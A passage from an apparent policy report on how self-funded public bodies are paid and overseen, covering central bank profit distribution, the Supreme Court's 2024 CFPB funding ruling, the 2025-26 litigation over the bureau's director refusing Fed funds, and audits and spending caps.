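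The jump was larger where political pressure was greater, where the public was more receptive to extreme political views, and where the governor could be reappointed. A governor who wants another term has a reason to avoid announcing a loss. A central bank can turn a small loss into a profit by setting aside less for future risks or by selling an asset that has risen in value.

More worryingly, central banks that reported small profits rather than small losses tended to have lower interest rates and higher inflation. The three economists conclude that governors' personal incentives affect their banks' reported profits and are linked to policy. The correlation does not prove that concern for profit led any bank to keep interest rates low, because weak political institutions could produce both high inflation and accounts adjusted to avoid showing a loss. The large losses the Fed openly reported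 after 2022 also show that a central bank can tolerate losses when its legal position is secure.

### What a published rule can and cannot do

A published distribution rule fixes in advance how much profit a central bank keeps and who receives the rest. The bank in the example has capital and surplus of 10 billion crowns, or 10 per cent of its assets. Suppose a law requires it to maintain that ratio, retain all revaluation gains and pay the rest of its profit to the treasury. If it earns 4 billion and its assets have not grown, it pays all 4 billion. If its assets have grown to 110 billion, it keeps 1 billion and pays 3 billion.

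Under such a rule, the government cannot demand an extra payment before an election without openly breaking or changing the law, and the bank cannot quietly build up a fortune or give one to a foundation. The treasury receives the money, and the legislature can decide how to spend it. The same reasoning applies to other public bodies that might earn far more than they need, including a state AGI project. Basing each payment on average profit over several years would also make a small loss in one year matter less, which would reduce the temptation to hide it.

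The rule still depends on honest accounts. If the bank values its assets too highly, it may pay out profits that do not exist, and if it sets aside too much for risks, it can keep money that belongs to the treasury. An auditor therefore has to test the valuations as well as check that the bank followed the formula. The bank must also calculate its profit before making any gifts, or it could record an endowment for a foundation as an expense and leave less to distribute.

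A rule does not bind a legislature that can rewrite it, as Congress did with the Fed's surplus. A president may also replace a governor who insists on following the rule. A buffer range narrower than India's three percentage points would leave less room for pressure, but it would also give the bank less freedom to respond to a real crisis. One compromise would let the board depart from a fixed target only if it published its reasons and a date for returning.

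## The 2024 Supreme Court ruling on the consumer bureau's funding

The Federal Reserve funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from its own earnings, before it calculates what it owes the Treasury. Lenders argued that Congress had no power to fund a regulator this way. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2. The Court defined an appropriation so broadly that the Constitution's Appropriations Clause will rarely stop Congress from giving an agency standing funding.

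### How the bureau gets its money

Each year the Fed's board must transfer the amount the CFPB's director considers "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, up to a cap. The Dodd-Frank Act set the cap at 12 per cent of the Fed's operating expenses for 2009, adjusted for inflation, so it does not depend on the Fed's current spending. In fiscal year 2022 the cap was about $734 million, and the bureau asked for $641.5 million. Congress has since lowered the cap.

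The bureau may save and invest what it does not spend, but the director must consider any surplus before requesting more. By September 2022 it had saved nearly $340 million, more than half of that year's request. The act also bars the appropriations committees from reviewing this money.

The act says the CFPB's money is not "Government funds or appropriated monies", which seemed to weaken the bureau's case because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the clause had other purposes. Even Justice Samuel Alito, who voted against the bureau, agreed that Congress could not settle the constitutional question by how it labelled the money.

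### The claim of double insulation

In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers usually repay from their next wages. One provision restricted lenders' attempts to take payment directly from a borrower's account after two had failed. Two trade associations sued, and one of their arguments was that the bureau took public money without an appropriation. A district judge in Texas rejected that argument because a statute authorised the bureau's funding up to a cap.

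The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision in October 2022. As FindKnowDo's *Second Circuit Court Finds CFPB's Funding Mechanism Constitutional* explains, the judges held that Congress had given up control of the money twice, first by freeing the bureau from regular votes on its budget and then by attaching it to the Fed, which does not need such votes either. If the CFPB drew its money from an ordinary department, Congress could still limit the bureau's funding by cutting that department's appropriation.

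The judges called this arrangement a "double insulation from Congress's purse strings". They also thought the bureau was less accountable than the Fed. Fisher's *SCOTUS Reverses Appropriations Clause Invalidation of CFPB Funding* explains that the bureau keeps its surplus, while the Fed must send its surplus to the Treasury, a requirement the judges regarded as a remaining tie to elected politicians.

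The bureau replied that Congress had authorised all of this by law. The Fifth Circuit held that the Constitution obliges Congress to use its power over money to restrain the executive, and that Congress therefore cannot give that power away, even by statute.

The Fifth Circuit cancelled the payday rule. Weingarten (2024) objects that it also struck down the bureau's entire funding provision without asking, as Dodd-Frank requires, whether the rest of the law could survive without the invalid part. When the case returned from the Supreme Court, the Fifth Circuit (2024) described its earlier decision as cancelling the rule and did not mention striking down the provision. But the court's reasoning could not easily be limited to one rule, because the same money had paid for everything the bureau did. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Ruling Chills Consumer Financial Protections* warned that the decision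 threatened many, if not all, of the bureau's past actions.

According to the National Consumer Law Center, no federal court had ruled this way before, although five Fifth Circuit judges had argued for the same result earlier in 2022. In *CFPB v. Law Offs. of Crystal Moroney* (March 2023), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, unanimously refused to follow the Fifth Circuit. It found no support for double insulation as a legal test in the Constitution's text, the history of the clause or earlier Supreme Court decisions.

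The Second Circuit also considered the argument that Congress had delegated its power to the director without enough guidance. Under the lenient standard for such claims, Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the judges thought it had plainly done so for the bureau's budget.

The Supreme Court had already agreed to hear the Texas case. It had discussed the bureau's funding once before, in its 2020 ruling that the president could dismiss the director. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fifth Circuit*, the justices considered the president's inability to influence the director through annual appropriations bills, but they did not hold the funding unconstitutional.

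### How Thomas defined an appropriation

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the Supreme Court's opinion. He first had to decide whether the constitutional rule applied, because it covers money "drawn from the Treasury" and the CFPB draws its money from the Fed. He held that it did, since the Fed would otherwise have paid that money into the Treasury's general fund. Both sides had accepted this.

They disagreed about what counts as an appropriation. Thomas defined it as a law that authorises spending "from a specified source of public money for designated purposes". He started with the Constitution's text. The Appropriations Clause identifies a source, the Treasury. The Army Clause lets Congress "raise and support Armies", but provides that "no Appropriation of Money to that Use" may be "for a longer Term than two Years". Thomas took "to that Use" as a sign that an appropriation assigns money to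 a purpose. Dictionaries of the period gave similar definitions, such as Samuel Johnson's "the application of something to a particular purpose".

A dictionary may leave out what lawyers and politicians took for granted, so much of Thomas's argument rests on history. He accepted that after 1688 Parliament usually limited how long its grants lasted, but it gave each monarch revenue for life to pay for the civil list. This covered the royal household and much of the civil government, including the salaries of ministers, judges and ambassadors. Many grants also let the Crown spend "any Sum not exceeding" a stated amount, so it could choose to spend less.

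The American states passed similar laws in the 1780s. Massachusetts set aside a third of the revenue from one source "for the exigencies of Government". Virginia gave its executive £10,000 a year for contingent expenses.

The new Congress was flexible too. Its first annual appropriations law, in 1789, divided spending into four broad categories, including up to $137,000 for the department of war. Congress did not vote a yearly sum for customs officers. A merchant paid the collector $2.50 when a ship of 100 tons or more entered port, and 20 cents for a permit to land goods. Collectors in the largest ports also received half a per cent of the money they took in.

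In 1792 Congress let the postmaster general use postage revenue to pay for carrying the mail. His salary of $2,000 came from the same revenue, and he could pay his deputies whatever commission he thought adequate, up to a limit. Both the customs and the postal arrangements continued each year without a new vote. They are the majority's best evidence because Congress made them within three years of its first meeting.

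Thomas also used the Army Clause to answer the associations' argument that each chamber must keep the power to stop an agency's money by refusing to renew it, which standing funding takes away. He replied that the framers understood the difference between temporary and permanent funding. Alexander Hamilton had explained in *The Federalist 26* that the clause's two-year limit would make Congress regularly debate whether to keep an army. The framers set no such limit on other spending, so Thomas inferred that Congress could fund at least some other things permanently.

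This inference is strong, since a general ban on standing funding would have made a special rule for armies largely unnecessary. It does not by itself rule out a longer limit for other agencies, such as ten years. But the customs and postal laws had no end date, and no justice claimed that they were unconstitutional.

The Court held that Dodd-Frank met this definition because it specifies a source, the Fed's combined earnings, and a purpose, paying the bureau's expenses in carrying out its duties. The associations argued that the bureau chose its own budget. Thomas answered that Congress had chosen it by setting the cap, and that the director could only ask for less, as the Crown and early presidents could when granted a "sum not exceeding" a set amount.

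The associations called the cap illusory. In 2022 the bureau requested 87 per cent of the maximum, so the cap did not force a cut that year, but a request one-fifth larger would have exceeded it.

### Kagan on later practice and Jackson on restraint

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by three other justices, agreed with Thomas and added that Congress had continued the same practice since the founding. Four of the seven justices in the majority therefore relied on later history as well. In 1862 Congress gave the army $76.5 million to divide among various expenses as needed. In 1934 it provided $950 million for projects that the president could choose "in his discretion". By 1880, 138 statutes already provided standing appropriations, and by fiscal year 2022 nearly two thirds of the federal budget did not need periodic renewal.

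That last figure is weaker evidence about regulators than it seems. Kagan's modern examples of open-ended spending are unemployment assistance and scholarships for veterans' dependants, which pay benefits to eligible people rather than fund an agency that writes rules. Her point that no federal bank regulator depends on ordinary appropriations is more relevant, because the CFPB took over most of its powers from those regulators.

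Alito objected that Kagan could not name another law with a funding scheme like the CFPB's. He also argued that two centuries of practice cannot change what the Constitution requires. Kagan thought the scheme did not need an exact match because its main features were old.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in a separate opinion that when the Constitution sets no limit on Congress's choice, courts should not look for one. She was also the only justice to focus on the risk of capture. In her account, Congress designed the funding to keep powerful companies from using the annual appropriations process to control their regulator, and the payday lenders who brought the case were the kind of companies it had in mind. She added that this did not make the policy wise, and that voters should judge it.

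### Alito's dissent

Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that "appropriation" was a term of art whose meaning came from Parliament's long fight with the Crown. In his view, it required real legislative control over where public money came from and how officials used it. He noted that the civil list, one of Thomas's exceptions, had caused a constitutional conflict, and that by 1782 Parliament had won the right to interfere in it. He also argued that the broad state laws of the 1780s, which Thomas had cited too, gave the executive less freedom than they seemed to, because state legislatures controlled their treasuries in other ways. Virginia's legislature, for instance, elected the treasurer every year.

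He also thought the comparison with the early customs service and Post Office failed. Those agencies had standing funding too, but Congress kept controls over them that it does not have over the CFPB.

| | Early customs service and Post Office | CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Merchants and people who used the mail | The Fed, from its earnings |
| Who set the amount? | Congress, through the fees and postage rates it fixed | The director, up to the cap |
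| What happened to a surplus? | The agency sent it to the Treasury | The bureau keeps and invests it |
| How broad was the work? | Collecting duties and carrying the mail | Writing and enforcing rules across consumer finance |

These differences show that the CFPB's director has more freedom than an early postmaster general. Thomas replied that Alito had never explained how the differences affect the meaning of "appropriation". If the clause requires Congress to control the source and use of money, Thomas argued, Congress does that by passing a law that names both. Alito's account describes what a careful legislature would do, but it gives courts no clear way to tell a valid appropriation from an invalid one. Alito listed six features of the CFPB's funding and called their combination "deadly", without saying how many of them an agency could lawfully have.

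Alito's hypothetical is harder for the majority to answer. He wrote that the majority's definition would allow Congress to name a source and let the executive take unlimited sums from it for any lawful purpose "until the end of time". He cited the French philosopher Montesquieu's warning that a legislature loses its power over money if it grants funds forever, and concluded that the CFPB enjoyed "a degree of financial autonomy that a Stuart king would envy".

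The comparison with kings is exaggerated. James II had an income for life that Parliament could not lawfully end without his consent. The CFPB's director cannot veto legislation, and Congress later cut the cap on the bureau's funding by an ordinary law. But a president who supports an agency can veto such a law.

Alito was more perceptive about the president's influence over the director. Since the Court's 2020 ruling, the president could push the bureau to request and spend what the president wanted by threatening to dismiss the director. A president could also use this threat to make the bureau request very little. Alito did not discuss that possibility, but it became important in 2025.

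### What the opposite ruling would have meant for other agencies

The Fifth Circuit had relied heavily on the novelty of the bureau's funding. Writing in the *William & Mary Law Review Online* before the Supreme Court ruled, Manaris argued that this reasoning threatened every self-funded agency, because lawyers can call almost any arrangement unprecedented if they describe it in enough detail. They could point out, for example, that the regulator of national banks sets its own charges, or that the housing finance regulator oversees a small group of very unusual companies.

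Manaris pointed out that conservatives also had reason to worry. Republicans in Congress disliked the CFPB's independence but strongly defended the budgetary freedom of the banking and housing regulators. If all three agencies had to ask for appropriations, progressive members could hold up funding for those two, just as conservatives could for the CFPB.

Alito tried to avoid this result. He said the other financial regulators were different because they charge the firms they supervise or serve, and he called the Fed's board a special arrangement "sanctioned by history". A ruling on his terms would therefore probably have spared them at first. Companies could still have sued, arguing that some other agency had too many of the six features. The national bank regulator may charge whatever is "necessary or appropriate" for its work, and Kagan mentions no cap in her account of that power, so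 the regulator looks freer than the CFPB in how much money it can get.

His distinction would also have encouraged Congress to fund regulators with fees from the companies they supervise. That would have protected Congress's control over public money but made regulators depend on their industries. According to Jackson, Congress had designed the CFPB's funding to limit industry influence.

The ruling removed this threat but settled only the funding question. Courts had relied on the Fifth Circuit's view to suspend two other CFPB rules, one on credit card late fees and one on small business lending data. Fisher notes that judges still had to decide whether those rules, and the payday rule, were lawful on other grounds.

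### How far the definition goes

The majority's definition of an appropriation requires only a source and a purpose, so it seems to allow Congress to let an agency take whatever it needs from the Treasury each year, with no cap. Kagan said directly that standing appropriations often name no sum. But the Supreme Court did not have to decide the question, because the CFPB had a cap, and Thomas used that cap to show that Congress had determined the bureau's funding. His early examples also had limits. A postmaster could spend only what people paid in postage, at rates that Congress had fixed. A future court could rely on these differences to reject an uncapped scheme without overruling the decision.

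When a law requires private companies to pay an agency, the early customs fees are a close precedent, and the majority treated a law letting officials keep those fees as an appropriation. The status of income from gifts and commercial sales is less certain, because the definition requires "public money" and the Court did not decide how far "Treasury" extends. It held only that money otherwise destined for the general fund is covered.

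According to Alito, the government's lawyer admitted at the hearing that, on this reading, private sources could pay for an entire agency. If a court treated such income as public money, a law naming it as a source would satisfy the Appropriations Clause. If a court held that the income never belonged to the Treasury, the clause might not apply. Either way, the clause would do little to prevent private funding, although ordinary statutes would usually still require officials to pay money they receive into the Treasury.

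A purpose as broad as "national security" would probably pass as well. Thomas approved of laws that gave money for "the exigencies of Government" or, in Maryland, for the defence of Chesapeake Bay, and Kagan added the large grants of 1862 and 1934. But the Court never said how specific a purpose must be. The CFPB's purpose is narrower than it appears, because Dodd-Frank and 18 older consumer laws set out the bureau's duties. An agency without comparable statutes would have little evidence of what its money was for.

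Such an agency might still lose under a different rule. Thomas wrote that there may be "other constitutional checks" on Congress's power to create and fund agencies, but he did not identify any. One candidate is the rule against delegating legislative power without an intelligible principle, which the Second Circuit had considered separately. Alito complained that the majority left open the general separation-of-powers argument, even though the Fifth Circuit had also relied on it.

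The Army Clause would apply however broadly Congress described the purpose. If part of the "national security" money supported an army, Congress could provide that part for no more than two years at a time. This limit could apply to an AI project run by the military.

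## What happened when the consumer bureau's head declined its money

The 2024 ruling confirmed that the CFPB could lawfully draw its money from the Federal Reserve, but the bureau gets the money only when its director requests it. In 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the president's budget office (OMB), stopped requesting it. Judges made him resume the requests, but the bureau's enforcement work remains much reduced.

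### A lower cap, then no requests

In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the bureau's yearly draw from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses. The cut was part of the same tax and spending law from which the Senate had removed the condition on state AI laws. In fiscal year 2022, the new percentage would have lowered the cap from $734 million to about $398 million, below the $641.5 million the bureau requested that year.

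The usual way to shrink a body with standing funding is to pass a law. When Congress did this to the bureau, it left more than half of the old maximum for its funding in place. Vought tried to cut the bureau's income to zero without a new law.

The administration had already tried to lay off more than 1,400 employees, according to Mondaq's *Senate Sends Levenbach Nomination To Be CFPB Director Back To President* (2026). The employees' union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington issued a preliminary injunction barring mass layoffs and work stoppages while the case continued. Vought then indicated in July that the bureau would need no money from the Fed for the rest of the year, according to *Court rules against administration's attempt to withhold CFPB funding*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions. The bureau drew on its savings instead.

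The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025) reported that in November the Justice Department told the courts the bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026. The department attached a legal opinion, dated 7 November, that the Fed could not lawfully pay the bureau while the Fed was losing money. Vought had asked for the opinion. Credit Slips' *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel* (2025) called the shortage entirely his creation, because the bureau's earlier legal position would have let it keep drawing money from the Fed.

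### Whether "earnings" means revenue or profit

The Dodd-Frank Act directs the Fed's board to pay the bureau from the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System" but does not define the phrase. If "earnings" means revenue, which is all the interest and fees the Fed receives, they can easily cover the bureau's budget every year. If it means profit, the Fed may have none.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, interpreted the Fed's "combined earnings" as profit in *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025). The idea came from Hal Scott, a retired Harvard law professor, and companies that the bureau had sued, who argued in 2024 that the phrase meant only what was left after the Fed had paid all its costs and dividends and topped up its surplus. But the Federal Reserve Act uses "net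 earnings" for the amount left after "necessary expenses", so "earnings" without "net" should mean a larger sum.

The office solved this problem by subtracting only the Fed's interest costs. A shop calculates its gross profit by subtracting the cost of its goods from its sales, before it deducts rent and office salaries. The office reasoned that a bank's interest payments are like the shop's spending on goods. The table shows the Fed's results for two half-years under this method, in billions of dollars.

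| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Interest paid | 89.1 | 65.4 |
| **"Earnings" on the government's reading** | **−8.9** | **19.6** |
| Operating expenses | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| "Net earnings" | −13.8 | 14.1 |

This reading gives "revenues", "earnings" and "net earnings" three different meanings, and courts usually prefer to give different words in a statute different meanings. Dodd-Frank does use "revenues" elsewhere. In its accounts, the Fed also says it sends "excess earnings" to the Treasury after covering its operations, dividends and surplus, which suggests that "earnings" means the amount before those deductions.

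The drafting history also gives some support to the government's position. A House bill of December 2009 would have made the Fed transfer a sum equal to 10 per cent of its total expenses without naming a source, but the final act named one. Congress did not restrict the source of money for the Fed's own board in this way. The office inferred that Congress did not want the Fed to add to its losses to pay for the bureau. Congress could also have thought profits were a safe source, since the Fed's profit for 2008, on the office's measure, was more than 160 times the bureau's first full-year budget.

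The office then cited the Supreme Court ruling that had upheld the bureau's funding because the law specified a source of money. It argued that if that source was empty, any payment would be spending without an appropriation, and the director had no duty to request it. It said he should instead report the shortage to the president and Congress.

Most of these arguments against the revenue reading have good answers. "Net earnings" makes sense as earnings after costs, which implies that "earnings" alone means the amount before costs. One weakness is that Congress would have used "earnings" and "revenues" for the same thing, but drafters of a very long law may well do that. The comparison with a shop or a commercial bank is also doubtful. A commercial bank pays interest to attract money that it can lend at a higher rate, while the Fed pays it mainly to control interest rates across the economy.

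The change from the House bill also does not show which kind of earnings Congress meant. Dodd-Frank lists what the director must cover in a report on insufficient funds, including needs above the cap. The office conceded that the list does not mention a funding source with no money. Congress probably never considered that the Fed might lose money for three years. If so, it did not choose to cut off the bureau's funding in that event.

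The Fed had kept paying the bureau throughout its own losses. Jerome Powell, then its chairman, told Congress that the Fed had studied the question carefully and that the law required the payments. The bureau's lawyers had also defended the revenue reading in court in 2024. Kaplinsky (2026) objects in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* that such practice cannot override the text, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must not defer to agencies' interpretations of law. Under the same rule, judges owe no deference to the Justice Department's opinion.

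When the opinion appeared, the Fed was also close to having "earnings" again on the government's own definition, so the government's argument was about to lose its factual basis. The Fed lost $19.6 billion in 2025, but only $5.8 billion of that in the second half. Its operating expenses in those six months were probably about $5 billion, so its revenue must have nearly matched its interest costs. In the first half of 2026, its earnings on that definition were almost 90 times the $221 million that it spent on the bureau. The opinion does not make clear whether new profits would have to cover the old losses first.

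### Three rulings against the government

The union asked Judge Jackson to confirm that the bureau could not escape her injunction by running out of money. She agreed on 30 December 2025. The injunction required the bureau to keep its staff and continue handling consumers' complaints, and both cost money. She held that calling the shortage a "lapse" was misleading, because it would be "the intended result of the defendants' own actions".

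Jackson also rejected the reading of "earnings" as profit. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, she relied on the word's ordinary meaning, the absence of the word "net" and the Fed's unbroken practice. The union had argued that the Fed was already profitable again, which would have made the dispute irrelevant for now. Jackson assumed that the Fed was still losing money, so she did not need a hearing on its accounts (Kaplinsky, 2026, *District Court Refuses To Modify Preliminary Injunction Against CFPB*).

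Vought complied on 9 January 2026. He asked the Fed for $145 million to run the bureau until the end of March, but said he disagreed with the ruling. The request was large enough that four like it would exceed the lower cap. The government did not appeal, but Jackson's order depended on an injunction that a higher court could still lift. A panel of appeals judges had lifted it in 2025, before the full court agreed to rehear the case and restored most of the injunction.

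Judge Edward Davila in California gave the bureau more lasting protection in March. Three groups that campaign for fair access to credit had sued, and he ruled for them without a trial. He held that the director had no authority to define or calculate the Fed's earnings, and so could not refuse to request money because of his own view of them. This reasoning answers the government's argument without relying on a dictionary definition of "earnings". Dodd-Frank requires the director to decide how much the bureau needs and the Fed to pay it, and the Fed had never claimed it couldn't.

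Davila also reasoned that, under the profit reading, the bureau would lose its money whenever the Fed made a loss. He thought this was likely to happen during economic upheaval, when consumers most needed protection. He ordered the bureau to keep requesting what it reasonably needed, and the order has no end date, as the Consumer Finance Monitor points out.

On 11 May the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. This surprised Kaplinsky (2026), who wrote in *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision To The Ninth Circuit* that the government had seemed ready to drop its argument. The Fed's return to profit had made the question less urgent, but a victory would let a future director stop requesting funds the next time the Fed lost money.

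In the separate dispute over staffing, the appeals court in Washington declined in June to let the administration immediately lay off about half of the bureau's remaining workforce. It sent the plan back to the district court for review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

On 25 September a third judge, Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia. The government had argued that Vought's January request made their case pointless, but the states replied that the bureau's future funding was still uncertain. Aiken held that the refusal broke the law on how agencies make decisions and violated the separation of powers. Legal 500 describes this as the first constitutional ruling in the dispute. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, one of the winning parties, says the new acting director must request the necessary funds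 (*Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026).

The constitutional finding matters because Vought's refusal worked much like impoundment. The bureau's money is exempt from apportionment by OMB, but Vought could get the same result by refusing the money as the bureau's head. All three rulings come from district courts, though, and higher courts could reverse them.

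### How the president kept control of the bureau

Since the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling, the president has been able to dismiss the bureau's director at will, so he could put someone in charge who did not want the money.

Trump did this without getting the Senate to approve anyone to run the bureau. Under the law on vacancies, an acting head can normally serve for 210 days, but the limit pauses while the Senate considers a nominee. Trump's first nominee withdrew in May 2025. In November, when Vought's time was almost over, Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, an OMB official who dealt with energy and water and had no background in consumer protection. Many observers saw this as a technical step to keep Vought in place. The Senate returned the nomination on 3 January 2026 without acting on it, which gave Vought another 210 days. Mondaq reported that he had said his goal was to close the bureau.

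Vought's time as acting director ran out on 1 August. Mark Paoletta, the OMB lawyer who had set out the constitutional case for impoundment, took over because he had become the bureau's deputy director in June. Vought reportedly stayed on as an adviser (Mondaq, 2026, *Deputy Director Paoletta Assumes CFPB Acting Director Role*). In September a Senate committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director on a party-line vote and sent it to the full Senate (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

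Standing funding helped the bureau survive. Because the law already provided the money, judges could order the director to request it. If the bureau had depended on annual appropriations and Congress had passed none, there would have been no money to request. The director must also make a request every quarter, so even a late court victory helps secure funding for later quarters. But Davila's order lets the director decide how much is reasonably necessary. A director who requests too little can defend the amount as thrift, and someone would have to sue again to prove it inadequate.

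Judges also have much less control over what the bureau does with its money. They can protect duties set out in law, such as handling complaints, but can rarely make an agency investigate a particular lender. The law firm Ballard Spahr reported in *The CFPB Has Retreated* (November 2026) that the bureau's enforcement was still curtailed and that private lawyers were preparing to bring the cases it had dropped. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, but the firm suggested that the bureau might regain its former standing on 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office.

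Parts of the financial industry had reason to want the bureau funded. Kaplinsky, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, notes that lenders wholly or partly supported many of the rules the bureau planned to write in 2026, and a closed bureau could not have issued them. America's Credit Unions had also raised concerns with the administration about the decision not to request money. The bureau had come under the control of President Trump, who opposed much of its work, and his supporters could argue that voters had elected him to change it. He was entitled to set new priorities within the law, but only Congress could repeal the bureau's duties.

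The abandoned House draft would have made defunding harder because it required the Fed to transfer a fixed sum, whether or not the director asked for it. Under the final act, the bureau gets no new money unless its director requests it. An automatic payment would not force a hostile director to spend the money well, but it would leave a reserve for the next director.

### The Supreme Court's two rulings on dismissals

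Other self-funded regulators had relied on their boards for protection, because a president could not dismiss the members and had to wait for their terms to end. The Supreme Court removed much of that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without claiming they had done anything wrong. The Court held by six votes to three that the statute protecting them was unconstitutional. It overruled almost all of a 1935 decision that independent commissions had depended on, leaving an exception only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" (The National Law Review, 2026, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor*).

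The reasoning seems to cover most commissions that write and enforce rules. A board still makes it harder for one person to refuse an agency's money, because a majority must agree. But a president who can dismiss members at will can assemble that majority quickly. For a regulator such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which funds itself from banks' premiums, freedom from Congress's annual budget may now mean closer control by the president.

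The Court treated the Fed differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, when it refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the Fed's board while her lawsuit continues. Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter* reports that the justices pointed to the central bank's "unique historical tradition". Her case is not over, so the limits on dismissing a governor remain uncertain. For now, the president can dismiss the CFPB's director, who has to ask the Fed for the bureau's money, but he cannot freely replace the people who run the Fed.

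## Audits and spending caps as substitutes for the annual budget vote

An annual budget vote makes an agency explain its spending and lets legislators limit that spending. When a public body funds itself, auditors can still examine what it spends, and a law can cap the amount. The Federal Reserve is audited but has no spending cap. The construction cost of its headquarters renovation more than doubled, and President Trump used the overrun against its chairman, who would not cut interest rates as fast as Trump wanted.

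### Three kinds of audit

A financial audit checks whether a body's accounts are true, a performance audit assesses whether the body used its money well, and a policy review assesses whether it made the right decision. If a central bank buys bonds, a financial auditor checks that the bank owns them and recorded them correctly. A performance auditor might check whether the bank's traders paid too much, but only a policy review covers whether the bank should have bought the bonds.

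An agency can record every payment correctly and still waste the money, so a clean financial audit does not show that the spending was worthwhile. An auditor who checks only whether the agency followed the rules may also miss the waste, as happened with the foundations of Hungary's central bank.

The Congressional Research Service also distinguishes oversight, the independent evaluation of the Fed, from disclosure, the Fed's release of internal information. The difference matters most in bank supervision, where news that a bank is in trouble could start a run on it, but an auditor can read supervisory files without publishing them.

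### The 1978 law and "Audit the Fed"

The Federal Banking Agency Audit Act of 1978 lets GAO, Congress's auditor, examine the Fed, except for its dealings with foreign governments and central banks, its decisions and actions on monetary policy, transactions that its rate-setting committee directs, and internal discussions of any of these. GAO can review how well the Fed supervises banks or manages its buildings, but not whether the Fed set the right interest rate.

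These limits became controversial after the financial crisis, during which the Fed's emergency loans peaked at more than $1 trillion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required a one-time audit of that lending. GAO examined the Fed's controls, the security it took for its loans and its handling of conflicts of interest, and reported in July 2011. It recommended clearer rules on those conflicts and on hiring contractors without competition. It did not judge whether the Fed's monetary reasons for lending were sound.

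Dodd-Frank also gave GAO lasting authority to audit how the Fed runs its lending programmes and bond trades, but it kept the ban on GAO reviews of monetary policy. It required the Fed to publish borrowers' names after a delay.

Representative Ron Paul and later his son, Senator Rand Paul, promoted "Audit the Fed" bills that would have removed the ban. The House passed versions in 2012 and 2014 by more than three to one. In 2016 the Senate voted 53 to 44 to take up a bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The slogan is misleading because an accounting firm already audits the Fed's financial statements every year, and the dispute is about reviewing its policy.

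Supporters argue that the GAO, Congress's own auditor, should be able to examine a public body with as much power over the economy as the Fed. They can now also point to the large losses on the Fed's bond purchases, which no legislator voted for. They see little danger in a GAO report because it would not change any interest rate. Opponents reply that legislators could order a review after every unpopular rate increase, and that the Fed might hesitate to raise rates if it expected a hostile report.

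The economic case for the Fed's independence rests on its officials' freedom from election pressure. The Congressional Research Service points out that this case does not assume the Fed's experts are wiser than politicians. After the pandemic, for example, some members of Congress worried about inflation before the Fed did. The Fed's mistakes therefore do not refute the case for independence. Even so, that case does not justify keeping the mistakes from an auditor. Delaying audits would answer much of the objection to them. The Fed already releases transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after about five years, and GAO could review decisions of that age without putting much pressure on upcoming ones.

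### What four self-funded agencies have to do

The table compares the Fed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

| | Fed | CFPB | OCC | FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Accounting firm; GAO may also audit, except on monetary policy | GAO, every year; a separate independent audit of operations and budget | Accounting firm, under the Treasury's inspector general | GAO, every year |
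| Inspector general | Shared with the CFPB; the Fed's chair appoints | Shared with the Fed | The Treasury's; the president appoints with Senate consent | Its own; the president appoints with Senate consent |
| Legal cap on spending | None | 6.5 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, indexed | None | None on its operating budget |
| Regular reports to Congress | Yearly, and twice a year on monetary policy | Twice a year | Yearly | Yearly |
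| Hearings | The chair, twice a year | The director, twice a year | When committees call one | When committees call one |
| Budget publication | The board publishes its budget | The bureau publishes its budget and sends its plans to OMB, which cannot veto them | In the Treasury's budget documents | The board publishes its budget |

The Fifth Circuit thought the CFPB less accountable than the Fed, but the bureau has heavier oversight duties and the only spending cap. None of the other measures lets anyone refuse an agency its money. Legislators who dislike what they learn can criticise the agency at a hearing or pass an ordinary law. Kruly considers both responses weaker than control over the budget.

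### How to set a cap

A fixed sum is the simplest cap, but at 3 per cent inflation it loses a quarter of its real value in ten years. The Securities and Exchange Commission's reserve has a fixed cap of $100 million, which Congress set in 2010.

Indexing the cap to consumer prices prevents that loss but can still leave an agency short of money if its costs grow faster. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year under a cap of $110 million. Consumer prices rise by 2 per cent a year, but the agency's costs rise by 4 per cent because it has to compete for scarce specialists. After *n* years the cap is $110 million × 1.02ⁿ and the same work costs $100 million × 1.04ⁿ.

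| Years | Cap ($ million) | Cost of the same work ($ million) | Share of the cost the cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.0 | 100.0 | 110% |
| 5 | 121.4 | 121.7 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 134.1 | 148.0 | 91% |
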